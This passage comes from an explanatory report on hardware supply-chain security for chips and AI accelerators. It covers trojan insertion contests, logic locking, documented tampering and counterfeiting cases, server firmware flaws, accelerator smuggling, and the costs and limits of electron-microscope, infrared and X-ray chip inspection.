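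| All three, with repairs by hand | about 45% | about 84% |

The winning team's layouts were the easiest to attack with the improved methods. Team B had removed every exploitable region from one of the hardest circuits to defend, but the attackers still inserted a trojan that leaked secrets from it. A layout that resists one year's attacks may still be vulnerable to later ones.

The 84 per cent figure depends heavily on repairs. The improved software produced only 18 clean insertions out of 108, or 17 per cent. The rest comes from the attackers' estimate, based on manual trials, that an engineer could fix about 81 per cent of the layouts that broke manufacturing rules. The organisers also told the attackers which storage cells held secrets and how fast each circuit had to run, which a foundry's staff might not know. Nobody manufactured the altered chips, and the attackers did not have to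 hide their trojans from later tests. The contest is therefore strong evidence against relying on a dense layout alone, but 84 per cent is not an estimate of how many trojans would reach customers unnoticed.

These circuits are tiny compared with an AI accelerator, but Knechtel and colleagues expect their results to apply to any chip, because the design software and standard cells are the same whatever the circuit does. A larger chip would give an attacker more places to hide a trojan. But an accelerator contains thousands of similar arithmetic units, and altering one would affect only a small share of the calculations. Yang and colleagues foresaw this problem with duplicate units in large processors. An attacker would probably do better to alter a part that occurs only once or a few times, such as a random-number generator or the circuit that holds the chip's secret key. Those parts are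 much more like the circuits in these experiments than the arithmetic units are.

### Hiding the design from the foundry

An attacker at the foundry can study the circuit and choose a target even when the layout is full. *Security Closure of IC Layouts Against Hardware Trojans* (2022) criticises earlier layout defences because they cannot prevent trojans aimed at a particular part without disguising the design. Split manufacturing and logic locking both try to keep the foundry from understanding what it is making.

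In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lower wires, and a trusted foundry adds the remaining wires. The first foundry never sees how all the gates connect. But layout software follows known rules when it places gates and routes wires, so a gate's position gives clues about its connections. Yang and colleagues cite research that used these clues to recover up to 96 per cent of the missing wires.

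Common forms of split manufacturing would not have stopped A2 either, because the storage cell it attacks is in the part the untrusted foundry makes. Yang and colleagues thought a split at the lowest metal layer might work. The trusted foundry would then have to align an enormous number of very small connections, and in 2016 nobody had made a chip that way. For a leading-edge accelerator, the designer would also need a trusted company able to finish TSMC's wafers at that precision.

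Logic locking needs only one foundry. The designer adds gates whose behaviour depends on a secret key and loads the key after the foundry returns the chips. With the wrong key, the chip computes wrong results. The foundry has the complete layout but not the key, so it cannot be sure what the circuit is meant to do.

In 2015 Subramanyan, Ray and Malik showed how to find the key for most of the locked circuits they tried. Their attack needs the locked netlist, which a foundry can reconstruct, and a working chip, which it might buy once the product is on sale. The foundry can't use the attack before the first production run, because no unlocked chip exists yet, but it could use it before a later run. A program called a SAT solver finds inputs for which different keys would give different outputs. The working chip gives the right output for each of these inputs, which rules out every key that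 would give a different one. Designers later made locking schemes that resist this attack, and other researchers looked for weaknesses in those schemes.

An attacker may not need the locking key to insert a trojan. Team A in the contest filled gaps with locking circuits, which an attacker cannot delete without breaking the chip. The attackers still got all their trojans into Team A's layouts, because each trojan connects to storage cells that hold sensitive data, and the rules required the defenders to keep those cells. *TroLLoc* (2024) combines locking with a denser layout, partly to stop attackers from undoing a defence to regain space. It also argues that researchers should test defences by inserting trojans, as the contest did, instead of only estimating how vulnerable a layout is.

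Both methods protect the designer more than the user. Flashbots notes that locking can assure a designer that the foundry follows the rules and does not steal the design, but the user still has to trust the designer, who knows the whole circuit and holds the key. If a dishonest engineer or the supplier of a licensed block has already added a trojan, the designer will lock it along with the rest of the circuit, and the foundry will manufacture it as designed.

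This kind of secrecy is also hard to maintain with an open processor. If the designer publishes the RTL, the foundry can read what the circuit does and compare it with the locked version to find the added gates. The designer therefore has to assume that the foundry understands the design, and must rely more on detecting trojans in the finished silicon.

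## Have hardware supply-chain attacks happened?

Governments and criminals have often tampered with electronic equipment before it reached its users, and several cases are beyond serious dispute. In those cases, they altered finished devices on the way to the customer, sold fakes, or controlled the company that made the product. Nobody has publicly shown a commercial processor with a trojan that a foundry inserted.

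### Interception, rigged machines and explosives

The best evidence of interception comes from the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA article that Edward Snowden leaked, describes how the agency diverted servers and routers that its targets had ordered. Staff took each shipment to a secret location, installed "beacon implants" in the devices, repacked them and sent them on. One beacon first made contact several months later, and the agency then used it to survey the customer's network. The article ranks these operations among the most productive that the agency's hacking unit carried out.

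After a leaked photograph showed NSA staff opening a Cisco box, Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began sending some equipment to decoy addresses (Schneier 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*). Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* notes that the leaked account gave no details of specific Cisco products or implant techniques, so customers could not use it to check their own routers. Documents leaked later, described in *Core Secrets*, suggest that undercover agents abroad may also have altered equipment.

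In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, drawing on internal agency histories, reported that the CIA and West Germany's BND had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. The company sold machines to more than 120 countries, and the agencies weakened many of the machines so that they could read customers' messages. The BND left in the early 1990s and the CIA in 2018. A customer could not have found the weakness by comparing a machine with its blueprints, because it was part of the design.

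In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, followed a day later by walkie-talkies. Hezbollah had bought both for its members. The explosions killed dozens of people and injured about 3,000. Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. Reuters reported that the pagers' battery packs contained a thin sheet of explosive, and that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners without finding anything suspicious.

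### Counterfeits and recycled chips

Counterfeiting for profit is far more common than sabotage. By 2008 the FBI had found about 3,500 counterfeit Cisco network components in the United States, some of them in military and government systems. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for running a large business that sold counterfeit Cisco equipment. Counterfeiters in China had modified older, cheaper Cisco devices to pass as new, expensive ones. Some of these devices ended up in systems that supported American fighter jets.

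Counterfeit chips often start as real chips too. A recycler removes them from discarded circuit boards, sands off the markings and prints new ones, a practice called remarking. The buyer gets a worn part, or one the maker never tested for the temperatures and speeds on its label. In 2019 a California court sentenced the distributor Rogelio Vasquez to 46 months in prison for selling old chips from China as new.

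Graphics cards are attractive targets because prices differ so much between generations. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake with laser-etched VRAM* describes a card bought used on eBay. Someone had shaved the markings off the GPU and memory chips and laser-etched false ones. heise online's *Almost perfect forgery* says the GPU came from the older RTX 3000 series and was mounted on a real RTX 4090 board. In another case, three of the four RTX 4090s that a customer sent for repair were fakes. According to Tom's Hardware, the swap is easy because the older chip and its memory layout look similar to the newer ones.

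These fakes did not work, so their owners soon found out, but a working counterfeit is harder to notice. In 2020 the security company F-Secure examined two counterfeit Cisco switches that were discovered only because a software update stopped them working. The counterfeiters had bypassed the switches' authenticity checks, but F-Secure found no backdoor. The motive was apparently money, although a spy could have used the same methods to get a working device past the checks.

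### The disputed Supermicro boards

In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had added spy chips the size of a grain of rice to server boards made for Supermicro, a Californian company. According to Data Center Dynamics, Bloomberg alleged that Amazon found the chips while considering whether to buy Elemental, and that Apple also found one. Bloomberg said that almost 30 companies were affected.

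Supermicro, Apple, Amazon and the NSA denied Bloomberg's story, and one of its named sources disavowed it, according to Fortune (2021). SecurityWeek reports that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre denied investigating such chips. Apple had stopped buying from Supermicro, but gave a different reason. According to The Register's *Decoding the Chinese Super Micro super spy-chip super-scandal* (2018), Apple said that a network driver from Supermicro's customer portal contained malware, which reached one of Apple's development machines. That would also be a supply-chain incident, but in software.

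Supermicro then hired an investigations firm, Nardello & Co, to look for malicious chips. The firm found none in current or older boards, according to the results quoted in iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018). This is fairly weak evidence, because Supermicro paid for the work and the alleged attack was on boards for selected customers. In February 2021, a second Bloomberg report said that the FBI had warned several companies about added chips, but Bloomberg did not produce one.

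In a letter to customers quoted by Data Center Dynamics, Supermicro complained about "the difficulty of proving that something did not happen." The complaint is fair, because no number of clean boards could fully disprove Bloomberg's case. A single altered board would prove it, but after eight years nobody has publicly shown one or published a laboratory report on one. The companies' specific denials deserve more weight than an intelligence agency's, because a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads its investors, while an agency might deny a true story to protect its work.

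In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed that the attack is feasible by demonstrating a prototype on a Supermicro board. He used a tiny part, added to the connection between a helper processor and the memory chip that stored its firmware, to change the code as it passed. This disproved critics' claims that the attack was impossible, but it is not evidence that anyone had carried it out against Apple or Amazon.

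### Has anyone found a trojan in a commercial processor?

As of December 2026, no published case shows a foundry adding a trojan to a commercial processor. Researchers built or simulated the trojans described so far. In 2025, China alleged that Nvidia's H20 accelerator had a backdoor but published no technical proof.

Two cases come close. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported an undocumented way to read and change the contents of a programmable chip sold for military use. But the feature was apparently part of the maker's own design, and other specialists thought engineers had left it there for testing. In 2013 the New York Times reported, from the Snowden papers, that the NSA had gained access to some encryption chips, either by working with chipmakers to add backdoors or by exploiting existing flaws. The newspaper did not name the chips, and a backdoor added by a chipmaker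 would be in the design before the foundry received it.

### Firmware that survives a reinstall

Someone who handles a server during delivery can also alter its firmware, which leaves no extra part to find. The server's remote-management processor, the BMC, is an especially useful target. According to Cloudflare, it can monitor the hardware, update the start-up firmware and switch the server on and off. *LightsOut* (2026), a set of conference slides on BMCs, adds that the BMC stays powered and connected to the network while the rest of the server is off. Malicious code in the BMC's firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system because that firmware is stored on a separate memory chip.

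In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant that attackers had put in the management controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. It could wipe the servers' drives repeatedly, and it faked firmware updates so that administrators thought they had replaced it. Nobody has shown that the implant was already there when the servers arrived, and the attackers may have installed it over a network.

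A recent series of flaws in Supermicro's controllers shows how hard it can be to keep malicious firmware out. Before installing an update, the controller calculates a digest, or short fingerprint, of the parts of the firmware Supermicro signed, and checks it against the signature. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Nvidia found a way to bypass this check, a flaw Supermicro disclosed in January 2025. An attacker could forge the list of parts to check, so that the controller verified the original code but installed different code.

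Supermicro's fix was incomplete. In September 2025 the firmware security company Binarly published a way to bypass it and disclosed a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Binarly (2025) warned that malicious firmware could give an attacker lasting control of both the controller and the server's operating system. The fix for the second flaw was also incomplete, and Ivanov (2026) returned to the problem in *Have you patched?* in January 2026.

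To use these flaws, an attacker must already have administrator access to the controller or trick an administrator into installing a malicious update. This makes the flaws less useful for gaining initial access, but an attacker who has access can still use them to keep it. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* also raises the possibility that attackers could distribute malicious updates through the supply chain. An operator would then install the implant during routine maintenance.

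### Accelerators that pass through unknown hands

American export rules bar the sale of the most advanced accelerators to China, and smugglers have set up long, secret delivery routes to evade these rules. In the largest case, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to divert them to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

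The group allegedly hid the loss by filling a warehouse with thousands of nonworking dummy servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers there in August 2025. Before a later government inspection, the broker Ting-Wei Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummies. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges, and the company is not a defendant.

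If the allegations are true, the manufacturer's own staff could not tell whether the servers were real by counting boxes and reading serial numbers. The same checks would be unlikely to reveal an altered controller inside a working server.

Other cases follow a similar pattern:

- A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.
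- In Florida, prosecutors say a sham property company helped ship 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025, as Fortune (2026) reports.
- Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips reached China.

These prosecutors allege false labels and paperwork, not changes to the electronics. But each intermediary had unsupervised access to the equipment, and the final buyer could hardly ask Nvidia for help. The risk of tampering falls mainly on buyers in China, and later on anyone who buys the same equipment second-hand.

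The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) carries a Reuters report that American authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had trackers on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the servers. The sources did not know where along the route the trackers were added. These trackers were for law enforcement, but a spy with the same access could add something malicious. Some resellers looked for the trackers and removed them, so people with a reason to open a server can find a crude addition.

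Repair shops are another point where hardware could be compromised. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted accelerators in China, so about a dozen small companies do this work instead. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) describes one that repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and another that repairs up to 200. They test software, diagnose memory faults and replace broken parts, typically on chips that have been used for two to five years. Without an official supply, some replacement parts presumably come from other broken or smuggled cards. A repairer could fit a worn memory chip to save money or, less likely, install altered firmware for a client.

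A buyer of a used accelerator can check part of it. In *GPU authenticity*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, the owner of two second-hand H100 cards worried that the cards' identification number belonged to a different version of the product. Someone replied that Nvidia's attestation could confirm, to a degree of certainty, that the chip was a real H100. Attestation would also succeed if someone had moved the chip from another type of board and got it to work, so it could not verify the rest of the card.

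### Are the attacks rare, or rarely found?

The public record contains few hardware attacks on computers. Attackers may seldom try them because attacking software or using stolen passwords is easier, or they may succeed without being noticed because hardly anyone takes equipment apart.

Even attackers who want to get beneath the operating system can often do so without intercepting hardware during delivery. The Stack reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA has confirmed attacks through a flaw in AMI's widely used management firmware that lets a remote attacker without a password create an administrator account. Network World's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (2026) reports that more than 36,000 controllers with another flaw were reachable from the internet in July 2026. An attacker with these options has little reason to corrupt a foundry,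 which would cost far more and could ruin the foundry's business if customers found out.

The way the proven cases came to light favours the explanation that attacks go undetected. Leaks exposed the NSA's interceptions and the ownership of Crypto AG, and the sabotage of the pagers became known when they exploded. No customer's inspection uncovered any of these cases, and Hezbollah inspected its pagers without finding the explosives. Counterfeits are discovered more often, partly because many of them break. A device with a good implant works normally, so its owner has no reason to inspect it.

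The two explanations probably apply to different stages. Interception and altered firmware are cheap enough for a state to use regularly, and the NSA called them productive, so the few public cases are probably a small part of the total. Foundry trojans are more likely to be truly rare. The Snowden papers covered a wide range of the NSA's methods, and the published files describe no foundry trojans. But the papers date from 2013 or earlier and come mostly from agencies of the United States, which did not control the main foundries.

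A survey of equipment already in use could help to decide the matter, but only if the inspectors chose it well. If attackers have altered a share p of the machines in a group, and the inspectors examine n of them at random and recognise every alteration, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose attackers have altered 10 servers in a million. Inspectors who examined 3,000 servers would have only a 3 per cent chance of finding an altered one. If they looked instead at likely targets, such as defence ministries and leading AI companies, and attackers had altered one in 50 of those targets' machines, 150 inspections would give them a 95 per cent chance.

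The organisers would also have to include some machines they had altered themselves, without telling the inspectors which. If the inspectors caught nearly all of these and found no other alterations, attacks of those kinds would have to be rare among the likely targets. If they missed most of the planted alterations, finding no others would be very weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Finding real implants would show that the public record is short because few people look. No government or company appears to have published a survey like this.

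## Can a finished chip be checked against its design?

To find an alteration in a finished chip, an inspector needs something trustworthy to compare it with, called a golden reference. This can be the layout the designer sent to the foundry, images of a chip that experts have already checked, or another copy of the same chip.

The layout is the best reference, because the designer can trace it back to readable RTL. But foundries' secrecy agreements prevent designers from publishing it, so outsiders usually have to compare chips with one another. As Flashbots points out, this can reveal a chip that differs from the rest, but not a trojan that all of them contain. Even a chip that matches the layout perfectly could contain a trojan from a licensed circuit block, because the match shows only that the foundry made what the designer ordered.

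Flashbots suggests a compromise for chips whose netlist is public. The foundry would give the layout and PDK to a few inspectors, who would confirm that the layout follows from the netlist and that images of a real chip match the layout. They would then publish the images for others to use as a reference. Users would have to trust that at least one inspector was honest, unless the inspectors could supply a cryptographic proof, which might take too much computing. The foundry may also refuse, because a company that keeps layouts secret has little reason to allow detailed pictures of the same circuits. It could turn away designers who publish them.

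An inspector with a good reference can choose between methods that differ greatly in detail and cost:

| Method | Finest detail | Does the chip survive? | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical tests | Behaviour only | Yes | Low enough to test every chip | Trojans with rare triggers |
| Electron microscopy | A few nanometres | No | Up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a microscope, and days per chip | Layers left unexposed, most dopant changes |
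| Infrared imaging | About 1 micrometre | Yes | About $180 for a basic camera, plus lights | Single gates, upper wiring, dopants |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 to 25 nanometres | Not at the finest detail | Time at a particle accelerator | Dopants, and nearly all of a large chip's area |

### Electrical tests and power fingerprints

Electrical tests are cheap, and manufacturers already run them to find defects. Many chips also test themselves and condense the results into a short number called a signature. But *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that an attacker can design a trojan so that the altered circuit still produces the expected signature.

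Inspectors can also take a power fingerprint by recording how much power a chip uses while it runs a fixed program and comparing the record with those of trusted chips. Extra circuits use extra power, but power use also varies normally from chip to chip, so a small trojan such as A2 can go undetected. Larger additions can also be missed. The hardware engineer Andrew Huang argues in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) that a few kilobytes of hidden memory would not change a small chip's power use by more than ordinary manufacturing differences do.

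According to Flashbots, random inputs and power measurements can probably reveal trojans that are always active. A trojan that activates only on a rare trigger is much harder to find this way, so an inspector has to examine the circuit itself to rule one out.

### Looking at every cell

A scanning electron microscope moves a beam of electrons across a surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. It can show features a few nanometres wide, but only at the surface. The inspector therefore has to remove whatever covers the transistors, which destroys the chip.

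Few groups have published a complete test of this method. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) published one in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, using four chips made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. They split into a red team, which hid changes, and a blue team, which looked for them. Because the chips had already been made, the red team altered the layout files instead. Each chip then differed from its layout file in ten places, as it would if the foundry had tampered with it.

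The team's dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, describes the ten changes. Four made it look as if someone had added a working cell where the layout showed only filler, and the other six made it look as if someone had replaced a working cell with a different one of the same size. In all, the red team changed 40 of 3,410,580 cells, or about 0.001 per cent.

The blue team milled and etched away the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells. Software then joined the microscope images, lined them up with the layout and cut out a picture of each cell. Where the layout showed filler, the software checked for vias, the small vertical connections that working cells need. It compared each remaining cell with a picture of the same type of cell from elsewhere on the chip.

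| Process | Cells | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The comparison software took only two to five hours per chip. It raised 517 false alarms, some caused by dust and debris, but a person could look through them fairly quickly. The three missed cells are more worrying because they were all replacements on the 28-nanometre chip, which was the most modern of the four but is still far behind current accelerators.

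Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was trustworthy and that the attacker made a visible change to the silicon. Their images show the cells but not the wiring above them, so they would not reveal a change made only to the upper wires. They would not reveal dopant changes either. To inspect the wires as well, a laboratory has to remove and photograph the layers one by one.

### Cells that look the same from behind

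Sharper images or better software might have caught the three missed cells. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tried better software on the same images. They recorded the position of every via, combined up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise, and checked which type each cell matched best. At 28 nanometres, they found all six replaced cells and reduced false alarms about replacements from 343 to 91. At 65 nanometres, however, their method mistook bright specks for vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with six for the older method. They recommend using both methods.

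But some cells with different functions have their vias in the same places. The 28-nanometre cell library had five such pairs, nearly all of them an inverter, which reverses its input, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. A sharper image of the vias would not distinguish these pairs. The 28-nanometre cells were also more alike on average than the older ones. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in newer processes, although one library at 28 nanometres is weak evidence for a trend.

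To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, the team altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, gave every program the operating system's full powers without any new wiring. The team did not manufacture the altered chips. This trojan has no trigger, so a simple test that attempts a forbidden operation would expose it. A version that waited for a trigger would need many more swaps.

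Designers can avoid the problem by telling the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five pairs. When the team did this, the 28-nanometre chip grew by 0.013 per cent, used 0.022 per cent more power and lost 0.047 per cent in timing. An attacker could still insert a banned cell, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. Designers have to ban the cells before tape-out, so this can't protect chips already in use.

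### From a small chip to an accelerator

All four chips in the experiment were tiny. The die of Nvidia's H100 accelerator measures 814 mm². At the speed of the 28-nanometre scan, one microscope would need

814 ÷ 0.962 × 36 ≈ 30,500 hours

or about three and a half years, to image it. With 42 microscopes, the work would take a month. The inspectors could cut one die into pieces, or they could give each microscope a different region of a different chip. Using different chips would be enough to find a change in the masks, because every chip has it, but could easily miss a change to a single chip.

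Imaging time also depends heavily on the microscope's settings. *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021), from the University of Florida, gives times from minutes to almost 31 days for a 130-nanometre chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 millimetres. Doubling the number of pixels along each side of an image made a scan take nearly four times as long. The H100 has much smaller features than a 28-nanometre chip and would need finer images, so the estimate of three and a half years is probably too low for the same microscope. A faster microscope could reduce the time.

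False alarms would also increase with die area. If their rate stayed the same, the older method would raise about 290,000 false alarms about replaced cells on an 814 mm² die, and the method of Dorschel and colleagues would raise about 77,000. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 210 hours to review those 77,000.

A government or a large chip company could afford all this for a few dies. It could start with the parts an attacker would most likely choose, such as the root of trust, because a square millimetre takes only about a day and a half at the 28-nanometre speed. But the inspection destroys the chip, so the result applies to other chips only if they are the same as the one inspected.

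### Infrared light through the back of the die

*Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a method intended to let users inspect, at home, the same chip they will use, without removing it from its circuit board. Laboratories usually inspect a sample or send the chip back by post, so someone could swap or alter the user's chip after the inspection.

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. An ordinary camera sensor can detect a little of this light with its infrared filter removed. The user shines an infrared lamp on the back of the die, and the light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest metal wires and returns to the camera. At 1,000 nanometres, a die 0.3 millimetres thick lets through about a tenth of the light, and the sensor has about a tenth of its best sensitivity.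 The image is therefore about 100 times fainter than one in visible light, but a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds can make up for the loss.

Huang modified a $180 inspection camera to do this. Laboratories already had a scanning-laser system that takes similar pictures, but it costs roughly a million dollars. The method works only if the chip's package leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as many packages for phone chips do. This requirement rules out some protections against physical attack, such as a coat of epoxy or a mesh that detects drilling. The owner of a small device can add epoxy after the inspection, but a remote user who relies on someone else's inspection cannot.

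Infrared light has too long a wavelength to show individual gates in a modern chip. In Huang's sharpest published image, each pixel covers 1.13 micrometres, while a typical gate in a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall. The image can show how many memory blocks the chip has, where they are and roughly how densely the logic fills each region. It can therefore reveal a completely different chip with a false label, or a large added circuit, but not a few swapped cells.

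Huang suggests closing this gap with a self-test that a small trojan could not fake. The test would mix data from the chip's normal operation into its result, so a trojan would need extra storage cells to keep giving the right answers. By a rough calculation, a few extra bits at 28 nanometres would change several square micrometres, enough to alter the infrared image. Flashbots thinks a digital trigger comparing 64 bits may also be large enough to show up. But neither has proved a minimum size for every useful trojan, and A2's analogue trigger is far smaller.

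### How much memory could a chip hide?

Infrared imaging works better on memory, because memory blocks are large and regular. A secure computer can clear or check all its known memory when it starts, to make sure no malicious code remains. This step would miss memory that the designer had hidden and that responds only after a program sends a secret sequence of numbers.

In 2026, Huang examined this problem on the Baochip-1x, a 22-nanometre chip with partly published source code. Any separate memory block would be easy to see in an infrared image, because even the smallest is far larger than the detail the image shows. A user can count the blocks and compare the number with the source code. The circuits that serve each block's columns are also visible, so an attacker could not widen a block without being noticed.

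Extra rows are harder to rule out, because the image does not show individual rows. One block stores 1,024 words of 32 bits in rows of four words, so an extra row would hold 128 bits, enough for some encryption keys. Someone who added the row in the source code would also need a larger circuit to select the rows, which Huang argues would be visible. Huang calls detection "a coin toss" if someone at the foundry customised the block by hand, but considers it probable at 22 nanometres.

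Huang concludes that an attacker could hide several kilobytes on a chip that nobody inspects, but at most a few dozen bytes on one that somebody has imaged. This is an expert's estimate from the memory's structure, not the result of a test with planted rows. The estimate also depends on knowing what the foundry's standard block contains. Memory blocks often include extra bits for correcting errors and spare rows for replacing faulty ones. An attacker who could take over this legitimate storage would not have to add any, and the image would match the reference exactly. To rule this out, the user would need the block's full specification and a way to test the spare storage.

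Even so, a few dozen bytes leave little room for malicious code. The attacker would also need logic to hide and use the memory, and that logic might be easier to find than the memory itself. If a block looked suspicious, a laboratory could examine it under an electron microscope, though this would destroy the chip.

### X-rays and the promise of a harmless scan

X-rays pass through metal as well as silicon, so they could in principle show every wire in a chip without taking it apart. Ordinary X-ray machines show the outline of a die but hardly any of its circuits, and no existing X-ray lens can focus sharply enough to show the smallest wires. X-ray ptychography uses a computer in place of the lens. The chip moves through a narrow beam in tiny steps, so that each illuminated spot overlaps the next, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step. An algorithm then works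 out what structure would produce these patterns. With scans from many angles, it can build a three-dimensional image.

The record for detail in X-ray imaging of chips is 4 nanometres, which a Swiss-led team reached in 2024. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, the team used an ion beam to cut a sample less than 5 micrometres across from a commercial chip. Cutting out the sample destroyed the chip, although the X-rays did not. The institute has also used laminography, a related method for flat samples, to image part of a 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres without cutting out a piece.

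In *BeST* (November 2026), Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues scanned a region about 42 micrometres square in a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller, after thinning the chip from the back. Small errors in the recorded beam position made the usual reconstruction unusable, so the team fitted a single three-dimensional model to all the measurements at once. This recovered the wiring with edges about 23 nanometres wide. They measured this sharpness at selected edges, so other parts of the image may be less clear.

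The calculation took 35 hours on one Nvidia H200 accelerator. An 814 mm² die has room for about 456,000 regions of that size, which would take about 16 million hours to compute. A data centre with 10,000 H200s could finish in a little over two months. Scanning is the tighter limit because the X-rays come from a synchrotron, a building-sized particle accelerator, and there are few in the world. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* puts the cost on a par with that of advanced electron microscopy.

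NIST has built an X-ray imaging system that needs no synchrotron. It directs an electron microscope's beam at a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip, and the platinum gives off X-rays. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, used the system to image about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a thinned 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours. An earlier detector had taken about 240 hours. The new images showed details of 75 to 80 nanometres, and the team thinks two hours would have been enough for similar quality.

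Even at two hours per scan, one such machine would need about 500 years to cover an 814 mm² die to the same depth of 3.3 micrometres, and the images would be too coarse for a modern accelerator. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, who include members of the team behind the 4-nanometre record, accept in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They plan to speed up scanning by taking advantage of chips' flat, regular layers. Newer synchrotrons also supply far more usable X-rays. These improvements could soon make it practical to scan a root of trust this way, but a whole accelerator would need a speed-up of several thousand times.

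### How many chips must an inspector destroy?

As long as only destructive methods show enough detail, a buyer has to examine a sample and use the rest. The formula for surveying servers, 1 − (1 − p)^n, works for a large shipment of chips too. If attackers have altered 1 per cent of the chips and the buyer destroys 300, the chance is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

or 95 per cent. If there is only one altered chip in a shipment of 10,000, the chance is 300 ÷ 10,000, or 3 per cent. The buyer would have to destroy 9,500 chips to raise it to 95 per cent.

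These figures assume that the inspector recognises every altered chip. If the inspector recognises only half of them, as the blue team did with replaced cells at 28 nanometres, the 95 per cent falls to about 78 per cent. One microscope working at the speed measured for the 28-nanometre chip would need more than 1,000 years to inspect 300 large accelerators completely.

Sampling therefore works much better against some attackers than others. An altered mask affects every chip made with it, so thoroughly inspecting one chip can be enough. To alter only a few chips, the foundry would need a second version of the mask and a way to keep the altered wafers separate, which more of its staff might notice. Someone who intercepts a delivery can alter just one machine for a particular customer, and a random sample will almost never include it. The known cases of tampering during delivery were targeted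 in this way.

### Inspectors chosen by lot

Most users can't inspect chips themselves, so they would have to trust someone who can. Flashbots proposes a system that spreads this trust among independent inspectors, such as universities, charities and companies in different countries. It works in four steps:

1. The seller lists every chip in a public register under the chip's public key. Inspectors and buyers register too, and inspectors may have to put down a deposit.
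2. A public lottery assigns the chips, or a sample of them, to inspectors.
3. The inspectors publish signed reports. A second inspector examines any chip that fails, and also rechecks some of those that pass, in case the first was careless or dishonest.
4. Another lottery assigns the approved chips to buyers.

The inspection lottery makes it hard for a manufacturer to send an altered chip to a friendly inspector, and the buyers' lottery prevents it from aiming that chip at a particular customer. The organisers could also include some chips that should fail, to catch inspectors who approve everything.

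Flashbots wants the system to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose that the inspectors catch an altered chip with probability q, that the manufacturer then loses C, and that it gains R if the chip gets through. Cheating loses money on average if

R < C × q ÷ (1 − q)

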